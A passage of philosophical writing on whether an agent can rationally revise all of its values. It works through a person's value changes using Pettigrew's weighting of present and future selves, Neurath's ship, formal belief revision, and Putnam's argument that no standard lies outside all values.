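Taking the pill wins if 12 − 9w > 10, which means w < 2/9. Ingrid should take it only if her present self gets less than about 22% of the weight. With equal weights the pill scores 7.5 and loses. (Aneri should join the police if her present self's weight is below 5/7, a much easier condition, because she has less to lose now and more to gain later.)

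The future self in the top row of the table still has L, F and H, and the one in the bottom row has the new values. The sum doesn't include what the vengeful Ingrid would think of a life spent being fair, because she exists only if Ingrid didn't live that life.

The preservation argument corresponds to w = 1, where only the present self counts and taking the pill scores 3 against 10 for refusing it. At w = 0, Ingrid would accept any change that her later self would rate above 10. When w is between 0 and 1, she can have a reason to give up values that her present self would rather keep, which the preservation argument seemed to rule out.

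Taking the sum requires a large assumption, that both selves measure utility on the same scale. The numbers that represent one self's values are partly a matter of convention, like degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling all the vengeful Ingrid's numbers would describe her preferences just as well. But if her 12 became 24 while the other numbers stayed the same, the sum would favor the pill whenever w < 2/3. If her 12 became 6, the sum would never favor it.

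Pettigrew considers several ways of fixing a common scale. One could set each self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, but then a man would raise the utility of his lemon ice cream just by imagining more and more horrible tortures. Another method, from the economist John Harsanyi, is to imagine being each person in turn and ask which position one would prefer. Ingrid could try this with her future self, but it is hardest in the cases Paul describes, where the future self is difficult to imagine. Pettigrew thinks neither method works as it stands, though he believes a related one can.

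Even with a common scale, the answer can depend on how finely the person describes her options. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone is deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie. Adopting beats not adopting 2 to 1 if the outcomes are just "adopt" and "don't adopt". It loses 0 to 1 if the outcomes also specify whether Sophie is an introvert and how the parent's beliefs and values will develop. He suggests using a description that includes everything the person cares about. Since Ingrid's selves care about different things, the description would have to include whatever matters to any of them, and she may not yet know what will matter to her later.

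The weight w raises a different kind of problem, because choosing it is itself a value judgement. Pettigrew leaves the question of how to set the weights to the second half of his book. Measuring how strongly the two selves feel could not answer it. Someone who thinks she owes a great deal to the person she will become will choose a lower w than someone who thinks of that person as almost a stranger. The present Ingrid has to decide, and she will use L, F and H to do so. Her later self might have chosen a different number, and Ingrid has no third self who could judge between them.

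It is also unsafe to use the same value of w in every case. Suppose a sect could make Ingrid so enthusiastic that her future self would score 100. Joining would then beat keeping her values whenever w was below 90/97, or about 93%. Pettigrew's formula allows the weights to vary with what happens, so she could give very little weight to a self that a sect had produced. To do that, she would have to say what is wrong with acquiring values in that way. Because of H, for example, she might object that the sect had lied to her. If she had suspended L, F and H, she would have no such objection, and no scores to enter for her present self.

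## Replacing every value at once or one at a time

The usual model for starting again from nothing is Descartes, in *A Discourse on Method* (1637). He resolved to discard all his opinions so that he could later adopt better ones, or return to the same ones after examining them by reason. His grounds were much like Ingrid's. He had concluded from his travels that people owe their opinions more to custom and example than to knowledge, and that the same mind would develop very differently in France than in China. He also thought that a house designed by one architect is usually better than an old one that several people have patched, using its walls for purposes they weren't built for.

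Descartes kept a good deal, however. Before dismissing any opinion, he settled on a method with four rules: accept nothing he could doubt, divide each problem into parts, go from the simple to the complex, and check that he had left nothing out. He also needed a way to act while he suspended judgement, which he compared to needing somewhere to live while your house is rebuilt. So he drew up a "provisory code of morals" of three or four maxims. The first was to obey the laws and customs of his country, keep the religion he had grown up in, and otherwise follow the moderate opinions of the most sensible people around him. He allowed that there might be equally sensible people in Persia, but thought it more practical to agree with his neighbours. He would judge what they thought by watching what they did, since many people don't know what they believe. He completed the code by reviewing the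 various occupations and deciding to stay in his own, cultivating his reason.

So Descartes valued truth, obedience, moderation and convenience throughout the rebuilding. He questioned his opinions but exempted the values he needed to live and inquire. He hoped to reach a perfect morality eventually, but never finished building one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Ethics*, he thought a perfect morality would require complete knowledge of the other sciences, and he left no systematic account of his ethics.

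Ingrid could copy him by questioning L, F and H while living by the customs of her town. This would be considerate to the people on the housing list, but it wouldn't by itself tell her which values to adopt. If she also used those customs to judge the candidate values, she would have kept a standard.

### Neurath's ship

In a 1913 paper, Otto Neurath, an economist and philosopher who later helped lead the Vienna Circle, criticised Descartes for thinking that only action needs provisional rules and that in theory one could advance from one certainty to the next. Neurath argued that inquiry needs provisional rules too. Stöltzner (2001), in *Otto Neurath 1913–1915*, explains that for Neurath, scientists must often decide before they have evaluated every option, and sometimes even a thorough investigation leaves them with equally probable alternatives. The wave and particle theories of light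 often seemed equally probable between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. Neurath recommended deciding such cases by an "auxiliary motive", a procedure that adds nothing to the matter in question. Tossing a coin is the purest example, but voting or instinct can also serve.

This is close to what Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser later called picking. Neurath thought an honest coin toss was more rational than inventing a reason. In a passage collected in his *Philosophical papers, 1913-1946* (1983), he complained of "pseudo rationalists" who claim insight where none is available. His advice would help Ingrid if her remaining values ranked two candidates equally, but not if she had no values left to rank them by.

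Neurath's best-known reply to Descartes compares people who revise their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never start afresh from the bottom. He used the image several times, including in 1921. When the sailors take out a beam, they must put in another at once, using the rest of the ship as support. Neurath added that with the old beams and some driftwood the ship can be "shaped entirely anew", so long as the sailors do it gradually. On his view they can replace every beam, but not all at once, though philosophers often cite the image to show how little anyone can change. His view also implies that the provisional moral code Descartes compared to a temporary house is part of the system being rebuilt.

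The German philosopher Paul Lorenzen objected in 1968 that somebody must have built the first vessel. He was thinking of language, and supposed that our ancestors could swim and had built a raft from driftwood, so people today could in principle jump in and start again. Even if this works for language, it doesn't transfer well to values, because a swimmer builds a raft to avoid drowning, and an agent with no values wouldn't mind drowning.

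A more important weakness of the image is that sailors can test their planks in a way that Ingrid may not be able to test her values. A rotten plank lets in water whatever the sailors think of it, and observation gives scientists a similar test that doesn't depend on their opinions. If there are moral truths that people can discover, they might provide such a test for values. If there aren't, Ingrid can test a value only against her other values and against how her life goes, which she also has to judge by her values.

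### Whether any value is exempt from revision

W. V. Quine, who made Neurath's ship famous, gave a general argument for this picture of knowledge in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He claimed that people can hold any statement true, whatever happens, if they make drastic enough changes to their other beliefs. He also claimed that no statement is immune to revision, not even the logical law of the excluded middle (that either a statement or its negation is true), which some people had proposed giving up to simplify quantum mechanics.

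The corresponding claim about values is that no value is immune to revision. This may well be right, but it doesn't follow that an agent could revise all its values together. Any ticket in a raffle might lose, but they can't all lose if there is a prize. If Quine's other claim also holds for values, Ingrid can keep any value she likes by changing enough of the others, so a conflict between her values never forces her to give up one in particular.

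David Chalmers (2011), in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, argues that Quine must mean that people could rationally hold on to any statement and rationally give up any statement. If Quine's claims only described what people might do, they would not be very interesting, because stubborn people can cling to anything. Chalmers then develops a reply by H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson, who distinguished giving up a statement because one now thinks it false from giving it up because its words have changed meaning.

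Chalmers gives the example of Fred, who believes that all bachelors are untidy. Fred meets a tidy unmarried man of 25 and says that the man is no bachelor, because bachelors must be over 30. Then he meets a man of 35 with a spotless flat and says that the man isn't tidy, because his sock drawer is a mess. Fred can go on like this forever. To find out whether Fred has changed the meaning of "bachelor", Chalmers asks what Fred would have said about the 25-year-old if someone had described the man to him before they met. If Fred would already have denied that the man was a bachelor, he had an unusual concept of "bachelor" all along. If he would have called the man a bachelor, he has since changed its meaning.

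Chalmers also states the test in terms of probability. Let B be the sentence "All bachelors are untidy" and E all the evidence that Fred acquires between two times. Let cr₁ and cr₂ be his degrees of confidence at the earlier and the later time. If Fred is fully rational and the content of B stays the same, then

cr₂(B) = cr₁(B | E),

where the right-hand side is how confident he was at first that B is true supposing E. Say that Fred begins 90% confident of B but would be only 5% confident of it supposing E. After learning E he should be 5% confident. If he is still 90% confident, either he has reasoned badly or he now means something else by B. Chalmers concludes that Quine's observations don't abolish the distinction between statements that are true by meaning and the rest, because one can still ask which statements people could rationally reject without changing what they mean.

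Ingrid needs a distinction of this sort. When she replaced F with mercy (M), she might have said instead that she still valued fairness and had learnt that fairness means giving more to whoever is worst off. Chalmers's question would help her here. If she would have agreed to this beforehand, on hearing the case described, she hasn't replaced anything. If she would have disagreed, she may have changed the meaning of the word, made a mistake, or come to care about something different. She can't use the formula to determine which, because it describes how beliefs should respond to evidence and doesn't allow for changes in what someone cares about. But asking the question at least keeps her from mistaking a new label for a new value, or from assuming that she has kept F because she has kept the word "fairness".

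### A chain in which every step has a standard

Neurath's claim that gradual work can replace everything is easy to illustrate. An agent begins with three values, a1, a2 and a3, and ends with b1, b2 and b3:

| Step | Replacement | Values that favour it | Set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 → b1 | a2, a3 | {b1, a2, a3} |
| 2 | a2 → b2 | b1, a3 | {b1, b2, a3} |
| 3 | a3 → b3 | b1, b2 | {b1, b2, b3} |

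The agent had a standard at every step, so it never had to pick without one. Ingrid went from {L, F, H} to {D, M, K} this way. Her case doesn't refute premise 3 of the argument that wholesale revision is arbitrary, because she kept some of her values at each step, even though none of the original ones survived all three.

But Ingrid never judged the final set by all her original values together, and she might have rejected it if she had. She replaced one value at a time, and judged each value only by the others she held at that point. By the standards of L, F and H together, {D, M, K} looks poor because it gives her brother no special place, treats strangers unequally and permits white lies.

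The value she examines first has no influence. A crude way to see this is to divide the backing for each new value equally between the two values that favoured it and trace the shares back to the original set. Half of b2's backing comes directly from a3. The other half comes from b1, which got half its backing from a2 and half from a3.

| New value | Traced to a1 | Traced to a2 | Traced to a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
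| b1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b2 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| b3 | 0 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| Average | 0 | 3/8 | 5/8 |

Of Ingrid's original values, honesty supplied 62.5% of the backing for her new ones, fairness 37.5%, and loyalty none. The exact figures aren't realistic, because real values don't support each other in equal halves, but the value replaced first will always supply none of the backing.

Justification may not carry through such a chain. Even if one set of values justifies moving to a second, and the second justifies moving to a third, the first may not justify moving to the third, just as a friend of a friend may not be a friend. Suppose a woman counts a relative's claim ten times as heavily as a stranger's. She is always willing to lower the figure by one, but would regard any bigger change as disloyal. After nine steps she counts the two claims equally, which she would have refused to do at the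 start. If she were equally willing to raise the figure by one, she could have reached a hundred instead. When approval depends only on how small a change is, a long enough chain of approved steps can lead almost anywhere, including to honour, self-reliance and revenge.

The rule even allows Ingrid to arrive back at L, F and H after a dozen replacements, each of which she judged an improvement. She can't have measured all of these improvements on the same scale, because L, F and H would then be better than themselves.

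Another problem is that an agent that could foresee every replacement might never begin. F and H favour replacing L with D when that step is considered alone. But suppose Ingrid can see that once she has D, she will use it to argue herself out of F and then out of H. The argument for preserving one's values now applies, and F and H both give her a reason not to replace L with D.

It would begin if it trusted its later judgement. Ingrid might accept D partly because, judging by F and H, she thinks that caring for dependent people will make her wiser about values in general. Then she has some reason to accept whatever she later decides with the help of D, even if she can't yet see why. Someone who trusts her doctor has a reason to see a specialist whom the doctor recommends, though she has never heard of him. She has no such reason to let her plumber choose her surgeon. Justification seems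 to carry through a chain when each set of values supports the next as a judge of values, and not merely as a set to live by. Even then it weakens with distance. If Ingrid had a 90% chance of being right to trust each successive judge, and the chances were independent, her chance of being right every time would be about 73% after three steps and 35% after ten. (These figures assume that there is a fact about who judges values well, which is itself in dispute.)

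One might object that requiring the original set's approval asks too much. Few people's values at forty would have satisfied them at six, and we don't usually think worse of those values for that. On this view, what matters to the final Ingrid is whether D and M support K now. The objection has some merit, but if only present support mattered, a recruit whom a sect had trained to have three mutually supporting values would be as well placed as she is. Ingrid's route matters too, because she changed each value for a reason she accepted at the time and could have refused any of the changes. This lets her answer the charge that her new values merely happened to her, but it doesn't give the original Ingrid a reason to want them, unless she had the kind of trust just described.

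In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich used Neurath's image of the ship and recommended going back to test the planks one had stood on earlier. Ingrid could examine D again using M and K. This might well catch a mistake she made at the first step, when she still had F and H. But she adopted M and K with D's help, so they would hardly be an independent test of it.

### How the order of examination changes the result

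In that chain Ingrid always replaced the value she gave up. In a simpler case she only removes values, and a lot can depend on the order in which she examines them. L and F conflict over her brother's flat, and H neither supports nor opposes either one. Suppose Ingrid examines her values one at a time and drops a value if more of the remaining values oppose it than support it.

If she examines L first, she drops it, because F opposes it and nothing supports it. She then keeps F, because only L opposed it, and ends up with F and H. If she examines F first, she drops it because L opposes it, and she keeps L and H. If she examines H first, she keeps it, and the outcome then depends on whether she examines L or F next.

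| How she examines them | What she keeps |
|---|---|
| L before F | {F, H} |
| F before L | {L, H} |
| All three together, each judged by the other two | {H} |

Three of the six possible orders lead to {F, H} and three to {L, H}. She has the same values at the start in every case, and she applies the same rule without error. Nor can she correct the result by going over it again. If she has kept F and H, then F will oppose readmitting L, and if she has kept L and H, then L will oppose readmitting F. (Philosophers have a related worry about reflective equilibrium, that people who start from different judgements may settle in different places.)

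The rule is crude because it ignores how much each value matters to her. If fairness always outweighed loyalty, she could settle the conflict in favour of fairness, whatever the order. But she usually lets fairness outweigh loyalty at work and loyalty outweigh fairness at home, so she may give up loyalty if she thinks it over at her desk and fairness if she does so at her brother's kitchen table. She could adopt a further rule, such as examining first whichever value she is least sure of, which would be a good reason for the order if she could tell which value that was. Otherwise the values she ends up with depend on which doubt happened to come to her first, and she has made an arbitrary selection without noticing it.

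Examining all three together avoids this. She still uses each value to judge the others, so it isn't wholesale revision in the strict sense. She also loses more values this way, since F and L eliminate each other and only H remains. She would get the same result by keeping only the values she would have kept in every order. Honesty requires her to disclose to her colleagues that the applicant is her brother, but it doesn't determine where she should put him on the list.

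### What formal work on belief revision adds

Since the 1980s logicians have studied how an agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Some of their questions closely resemble Ingrid's, but their results are about beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and it is disputed whether any similar standard applies to values. The results can show which patterns of change are possible or consistent, but they can't show that a change of values is justified.

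Olsson (2011), in *Functional vs. Relational Approaches to Belief Revision*, asks whether an agent's old beliefs and a new piece of information together determine a single rational result. In the standard theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, a revision has to satisfy eight postulates, and more than one way of revising satisfies them all. Among other things, the agent must accept the new information, end up with consistent beliefs if the information is itself consistent, and change its beliefs no more than necessary.

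Say Ingrid believes that her brother posted a form on Monday and that everything posted on Monday arrives by Wednesday. On Thursday she learns that the form hasn't arrived. She has to give up one of the two beliefs, and logic doesn't determine which. Gärdenfors thought logic should leave this open. The theory therefore adds a selection function, which represents the agent's preferences among the largest sets of old beliefs the agent could keep. If several sets tie for best, the agent keeps only what they have in common. Other theorists prefer to accept several results as reasonable, but Olsson defends suspending judgement as a sensible way to break ties.

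When applied to values, the selection function would have to represent a preference between keeping F and keeping L, and that preference would be another value. The tie-breaking rule gives {H}, the only value that {F, H} and {L, H} share. Suspending judgement in this way is more attractive for beliefs than for values, because Ingrid can often wait to find out what happened to the form, but she can't leave her brother's place on the list undecided for long. Descartes wanted a provisional morality for the same reason, and Neurath might have advised her to decide by tossing a coin.

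A second line of research concerns where a series of revisions can lead. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, represents an agent's state as a ranking of possible situations from most to least believed, with ties allowed. An example is a holidaymaker who thinks it most likely that the day will be sunny and a certain beach restaurant open, then that it will be cloudy and the restaurant open, then sunny and closed, and finally cloudy and closed:

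sunny-open > cloudy-open > sunny-closed > cloudy-closed

In "natural revision", the agent takes the most believed situations that fit the new information and moves them to the top, leaving everything else in order. If the holidaymaker revises by "cloudy and open", then by "sunny and closed", and then by "cloudy and closed", the ranking becomes

cloudy-closed > sunny-closed > cloudy-open > sunny-open,

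which is the original upside down. Each revision moved only one situation, and at no point did the holidaymaker rank everything level. This is a small formal counterpart to Neurath's ship.

Liberatore compares ten revision methods, and none can turn every ranking of situations into every other. Natural revision and two others can reverse a whole ranking but can't make two situations tie that didn't already tie. Four others can reach every ranking except the blank one, in which all situations tie. The remaining three can't reverse every ranking or reach every ranking from the blank one.

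Suppose that a method always makes the agent believe the new information, and that learning a truism never changes anything. An agent that acquires beliefs this way can't reach the blank ranking, which represents complete ignorance, unless it starts there. If the agent revised by A and arrived at the blank ranking, every situation would be among the most believed, so A would be true in all of them. Then A would be a truism, and learning it would have changed nothing, so the agent must have been blank already. To do what Descartes proposed, the agent would need a separate operation that removes beliefs.

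Some of Liberatore's proofs work by first clearing away the old beliefs and then building up the new ones. He wonders whether this is only a mathematical trick or whether people, too, might find it easier to forget everything than to change entrenched beliefs, but he leaves the question open. The answer would matter a good deal for values, but it would concern only how easy the change is. In all these methods, the agent accepts new information when it arrives. Ingrid can't adopt a new value this way, because she first needs a reason to accept it, and the mathematics doesn't supply one.

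Logicians also distinguish learning several things together from learning them in turn. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, calls these package revision and iterative revision. An agent may keep most of its old beliefs in package revision, so this distinction is different from the one between replacing all of one's values at once and replacing them in steps.

Rudolph and Sauerwald, in *Mutual Irreducibility of Revision and Multiple Revision* (2026), show that in general neither revising by one sentence nor revising by a set of sentences can be reduced to the other. Logicians already knew that revising by a set can't always be reduced to revising by one sentence, because a set can be infinite and many logics don't allow an infinitely long sentence that combines all its members. Rudolph and Sauerwald prove the converse, partly with an example about three possibilities, A, B and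 C. An agent that learns "A or B" concludes A. If it learns "B or C", it concludes B, and if it learns "C or A", it concludes C. Each response is acceptable by itself. The example uses a special logic in which no single sentence means "A, B or C", so an agent that revises by single sentences never has to choose among all three. But an infinite set of sentences can narrow the possibilities down to these three. An agent that revises by sets must then choose the best of them, and none is best because the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

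Ingrid might have preferences like these among value systems, and she might never discover it if she only compared the systems in pairs, so considering all the candidates together has an advantage. The theorem doesn't apply to her three values, though. In ordinary propositional logic, where a finite set can express anything the agent needs to learn, each kind of revision can be defined in terms of the other.

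Even in this simple setting, learning two claims together can differ from learning a single claim that combines them. Chandler and Booth, in *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* (2025), discuss an engineer who comes to believe that both the adder and the multiplier in a circuit are working, and then finds that the multiplier is broken. Until that discovery, her beliefs are the same whether she accepted one claim, "both are working", or two claims at the same time. In the first case, under a common principle of revision, she would give up the whole claim and no longer have a view about the adder. In the second, it seems she should go on believing that the adder works.

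Something similar is plausible for values. Ingrid might adopt care for dependent people, mercy and kindness as a single creed because she admires a colleague who lives by it. If she later decides that the colleague's kindness is mostly cowardice, she may lose her reason for all three. If she had adopted each value on its own merits, she could give up kindness and keep the other two.

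## Putnam's objection: no standard of selection lies outside all values

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1926–2016) argued that coherence and simplicity are values too, and that no standard lies outside all values. This is an objection to selecting new values by those two standards, as Ingrid might hope to do. They seem independent of any particular morality, because logicians want beliefs on any subject to be consistent and scientists prefer simple theories in every field. An agent that has suspended loyalty, fairness and honesty can still notice that a value system contradicts itself.

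Putnam made this case in passing, while attacking the idea that facts and values are separate. He discussed thinkers who reject all existing morality only briefly, near the end of *Reason, Truth, and History* (1981). The argument below is in Putnam's style, but it is a reconstruction, and he never set it out in these steps:

1. An agent can select a value system for a reason only if it has a standard.
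2. Coherence, simplicity and the other standards that look neutral are values.
3. When people disagree about what is rational, they have no neutral conception of rationality to appeal to.
4. People get their standards, and the words they state them in, from a tradition.
5. So people can reach a better morality only by working from within a tradition.
6. Anyone who claims to have left the whole tradition still uses parts of it, and has no reason for using those parts and ignoring the rest.

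The five-premise argument said only that a standard from outside the agent's values would have no authority for it. Putnam's objection goes further, since a standard that the agent does take itself to have a reason to follow is already one of its values. (C. S. Lewis had argued along similar lines in 1943.)

### Coherence and simplicity

In *Beyond the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (1982), Putnam begins with how scientists choose between theories. He agrees with Quine that they have no formal method. When a theory conflicts with an apparent observation, they sometimes give up the theory and sometimes the observation. When two theories both fit the observations, they have to use other standards, such as simplicity. Putnam says that physicists accepted Einstein's theory of gravitation and rejected Alfred North Whitehead's fifty years before anyone thought of an experiment that could decide between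 them. Einstein's theory seemed the simpler way to get from special relativity to an account of gravity. Another standard is conservatism, the preference for keeping established principles. Einstein redefined momentum so that physicists could go on saying that elastic collisions conserve it. Sometimes simplicity favours one theory and conservatism another, and there is no rule for weighing one against the other.

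Putnam rejects two ways of denying that these standards are values. The first holds that calling a theory simple only expresses a liking for it. Putnam objects that this would make it entirely subjective whether anyone is justified in believing anything. The second holds that "simple" names a neutral property that some people happen to like, as some people like blue. He replies that "simple" and "coherent", like "kind" and "honest", are terms of praise that guide what people do. In the right setting, calling a theory coherent, simple and explanatory is saying that people ought to accept it.

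The second alternative is better than he allows. The number of words it takes to state a theory is a neutral property, but it gives nobody a reason to prefer a theory until they count a lower number as better. Someone with a standing commitment to doing so has a value, which is all step 2 requires.

Ingrid would soon have to make trade-offs too. Suppose she tests two value systems on twenty housing cases. The first has a single value, "Obey your grandmother", and never contradicts itself, but her grandmother had no opinion about six of the cases. The second combines mercy, fairness and thrift, and covers all twenty cases but gives opposite verdicts in three. Whether six gaps are worse than three contradictions depends on what she wants a value system for. A clerk who has to decide every case by Friday, for example, might prefer the system with three contradictions.

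Putnam rejects the view that epistemic values are only tools for prediction, which is useful whatever one's morality. On this view, scientists prefer coherent and simple theories because such theories predict well. His reply is aimed at the logical positivists, who held that a statement has cognitive meaning only if it contributes, however indirectly, to predicting what people will sense. That claim doesn't help anyone predict anything, so it is meaningless by its own test. Putnam adds that people who argue that reason serves only prediction show by arguing that they have other intellectual interests.

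This reply works against the claim that reason has no other purpose, but not against the more modest claim that simplicity is valuable in science because it helps with prediction. The modest claim may be true. But if simple theories are better only because they predict better, that gives Ingrid no reason to want a simple morality, because she isn't trying to predict anything when she compares mercy with revenge.

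### When rationality is what people disagree about

Putnam thinks people's views about coherence and simplicity have a history, just as their views about justice do. People disagree about both, across cultures and within them. If Ingrid and a member of the sect disagree about what counts as a good reason, she can't settle the matter by appealing to good reasons, because he will dispute that they are good.

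She might try to avoid the dispute by speaking only of what each culture's standards justify. By her town's standards, {D, M, K} ranks higher, and by the sect's, obedience does. Putnam imagines the philosopher Richard Rorty making a similar suggestion, and replies that it treats facts about what a culture's standards are, and what accords with them, as objective. If those facts are relative too, nobody can distinguish being right from thinking one is right. It also isn't clear how to count cultures, since one could say that each person has her own.

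A careful relativist could accept that there are objective facts about cultures and be a relativist only about justification. Putnam's reply doesn't refute this position, but the position doesn't help Ingrid, because she would still have to decide whose standards to use even if she knew what each culture's standards favour.

The lack of a neutral conception of rationality often causes little trouble in practice. Two people who disagree about whether simplicity matters may both reject a theory that contradicts itself. Consistency is a value too, but because neither person disputes it, they can use it to settle other questions. Putnam's point becomes a problem only when people dispute the standard they are using, or when someone, like Ingrid, has resolved not to rely on any standard.

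### The super-Benthamites

Ingrid could try to collect the facts first and choose her values afterwards. Putnam's best-known example against this approach is in his book chapter *Fact and value* (1981). He imagines that the inhabitants of Australia are super-Benthamites, named after the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who judged actions by the pleasure and pain they produce. Super-Benthamites always do whatever produces the most pleasure overall, even if the rest of us find it horrible.

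At first the super-Benthamites seem to agree with us about the facts and to disagree only about what to do. Putnam thinks this would not last. They don't think it dishonest to tell a lie that increases the general pleasure, so over time they come to use "honest" very differently from us, along with "considerate" and "good citizen". They invent precise terms for kinds of pleasure and lose many of our words for character. Eventually they describe nearly every situation between people differently.

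A super-Benthamite in Ingrid's job would not tell her colleagues that an applicant was her brother if the news would upset them and change nothing. Ingrid would say that the super-Benthamite had deceived them, but the super-Benthamite would say that she had been considerate and would not think this description left anything out.

In *Objectivity and the Science/Ethics Distinction*, Putnam calls this the entanglement of fact and value, and credits the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch with reviving the theme. Murdoch distinguished abstract ethical concepts such as "good" and "right", now called thin, from more descriptive ones such as "cruel" and "inconsiderate", now called thick. She and John McDowell argued that nobody can state the descriptive part of "cruel" without using that word or another like it. To apply the word to new cases, a speaker has to understand the concerns it serves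 and be able to identify with them in imagination. Once people have decided whether a woman is "impertinent" or "unstuffy", they have often largely decided what to think of her. Putnam also doubts that political opponents, such as a Nazi and an anti-Nazi, ever agree on the facts and differ only in their values.

Putnam overstates this. Ingrid and the super-Benthamite agree that the applicant is a brother and that nobody told the colleagues. They disagree about which facts matter and how to describe them. Even so, their disagreement is a problem for Ingrid's plan, because a list of the facts that everyone accepts would omit most of what she wants to know about the lives she is comparing. If she describes those lives more fully, she has to decide whether a life of revenge consists of settling debts or of hurting people.

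However, the example doesn't show that she must hold any particular value. McDowell requires a speaker to identify with a concern in imagination, and a novelist can do that for a vengeful character without being vengeful. Ingrid could describe each value system in the terms its followers would use. She would then have several full descriptions, none of them neutral, and would still need a standard for choosing among the systems.

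### Whether facts depend on values

Putnam sometimes made a bolder claim, that without coherence, simplicity and similar values "we have no world and no facts". Bergström (2002), in *Putnam on the Fact-Value Dichotomy*, grants for the sake of argument that values guide scientists when they choose theories, but denies that this makes the facts depend on values. Let F be the statement that smoking causes cancer, and V the epistemic values that scientists rely on when they accept F. Bergström distinguishes three claims:

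- (A) Scientists accept F partly because they, or other scientists, accept V.
- (B) F can't be true unless V is true.
- (C) The truth of V is evidence for F.

Putnam's observations about science support (A), but neither (B) nor (C) follows from (A). Medical researchers don't cite the value of coherence as evidence that smoking causes cancer. If smoking causes cancer, it does so because of how human bodies work, and it would do so even if coherence had no value. Bergström thinks Putnam's phrase "have a world" is ambiguous. It can mean having beliefs about a world or living in one, and only the first depends on standards for accepting beliefs. He also points out that a child can correctly say that it is raining without knowing anything about scientific inquiry.

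Bergström also derives a strange result from the theory of truth that Putnam held at the time. On that theory, a statement is true if people in ideal conditions for judging it would be justified in accepting it and not its negation. The derivation goes like this:

1. "Snow is white" is true if and only if people in ideal conditions ought to accept it and ought not to accept its negation.
2. "Snow is white" is equivalent to "'Snow is white' is true".
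3. So "Snow is white" is equivalent to a claim about what people ought to accept.

Since the same reasoning applies to any statement, every statement would be evaluative. Bergström would avoid this conclusion by rejecting line 2 for any theory that makes truth a matter of what people ought to accept. Putnam had abandoned that theory of truth by 1994, though he later published *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2002).

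Bergström seems right that facts don't depend on epistemic values in the way Putnam suggested. But the objection to starting afresh is about an agent selecting values. Even if the causes of cancer don't depend on Ingrid's standards, she needs standards to decide what they are, so (A) is enough for step 2. Bergström's distinction does leave room for moral truths that don't depend on anyone's standards. If there are such truths, Ingrid and the member of the sect could disagree about every standard and one of them could still be right.

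Bergström's own position doesn't help someone who wants to select values from neutral ground either. He defends a version of Hume's law, which says that purely factual statements never entail purely evaluative ones. Suppose he is right, and Ingrid has a complete and neutral description of every life she might lead. That description still won't entail that she should value mercy more than revenge. Putnam, unlike Bergström, denies that she could have such a description, but on either view she needs a value as well as a description to make a choice.

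### Williams's absolute conception

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that science might describe the world from outside every tradition, but that ethics couldn't. As Putnam explains, Williams accepts in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that statements using thick concepts, such as chastity, can be true. A member of a culture that uses the concept can know that Mary is chaste. An outsider who doesn't share the concerns behind the word can't use it as its members do, even if he knows when they would apply it.

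But Williams distinguishes what is true from what is absolutely true. "Grass is green" is true, but beings from Alpha Centauri with different eyes might have no use for the concept of green. An absolute conception would describe the world as it is "anyway", using only concepts that all competent investigators would eventually arrive at because of how things are. Williams thinks physics could in principle give such a description and that it would contain no values. If he is right, people can appeal, at least in science, to something that doesn't depend on their tradition.

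One of Putnam's replies is that nobody has shown that science is converging on a single picture. When theories change, the equations tend to survive, but the pictures that explain them may not. Poisson's equation, from Newton's theory of gravity, still describes gravitational fields approximately, but general relativity completely changed the account of what gravity is. Another theory may replace that account too. Physicists can also describe the same system either as particles or as fields. These examples show that convergence is uncertain, but they don't rule it out.

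Putnam's other main reply is that the phrase "because that is how things are" explains nothing unless some real relation connects true statements to the world. Physics doesn't describe such a relation, and Williams counts facts about meaning as belonging to a perspective. But Williams needs such facts to say what "absolute" means, so the idea of an absolute conception belongs to a perspective too. This reply is stronger than the first, though it relies on Putnam's controversial view that no physical theory could explain how words refer to things.

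Putnam also thinks that real cases undermine the way Williams separates science from ethics. Williams says that modern people can call the Aztecs' beliefs about their gods false, but that it makes no sense for them to judge a way of life so distant from their own. Yet the Aztecs sacrificed people because they believed the gods would otherwise be angry. If we can call the belief false, Putnam asks, why can't we call the practice wrong? Williams could answer that these are separate questions, since someone might think human sacrifice wrong even if the gods were real. But he would then be accepting that people can judge the practice. Putnam also points out that an atheist can reject the religion of the Amish and admire how they help each other, so people don't have to accept or reject a culture as a whole.

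An absolute conception would not help Ingrid choose her values, because it would contain none. Williams even thinks that trying to take such a distant view can do harm. People who learn that colours depend on human eyes go on using colour words, because all humans share the interests those words serve. But different societies have conflicting ethical concerns, so people who realise that theirs are local may find it hard to go on using their ethical concepts. Something like this happened to Ingrid when she traced L, F and H to her upbringing. Putnam agrees that reflection can destroy what people took to be ethical knowledge, and denies only that there is a standpoint distant enough for reflection to destroy all of it.

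### Criticising a tradition from within

Mark Lilla (1984), reviewing Putnam's book for *Partisan Review*, quotes the passage in which Putnam connects rationality to tradition. Putnam writes that using any word involves a person in a tradition, which people extend and criticise as they apply the word in new contexts. He accepts that people can interpret their tradition in different ways, but argues that nobody could apply a word from entirely outside it. He concludes that we can hope for a better conception of morality only "if we operate from within our tradition".

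The point about words doesn't establish step 5. An atheist inherits the word "God" and uses it to say that there isn't one. Ingrid could learn "honour" from her grandmother and use it to explain what she dislikes about honour. To support step 5, Putnam needs people to inherit standards as well as words. They surely do at first, since nobody is born with a view about what makes a good argument. But where people get their first standards doesn't determine how far they can depart from them. Neurath's sailors inherit a ship and may eventually replace all of its timbers. Step 5 is plausible if it means that people have to start within a tradition, but much less plausible if it means that they have to end there.

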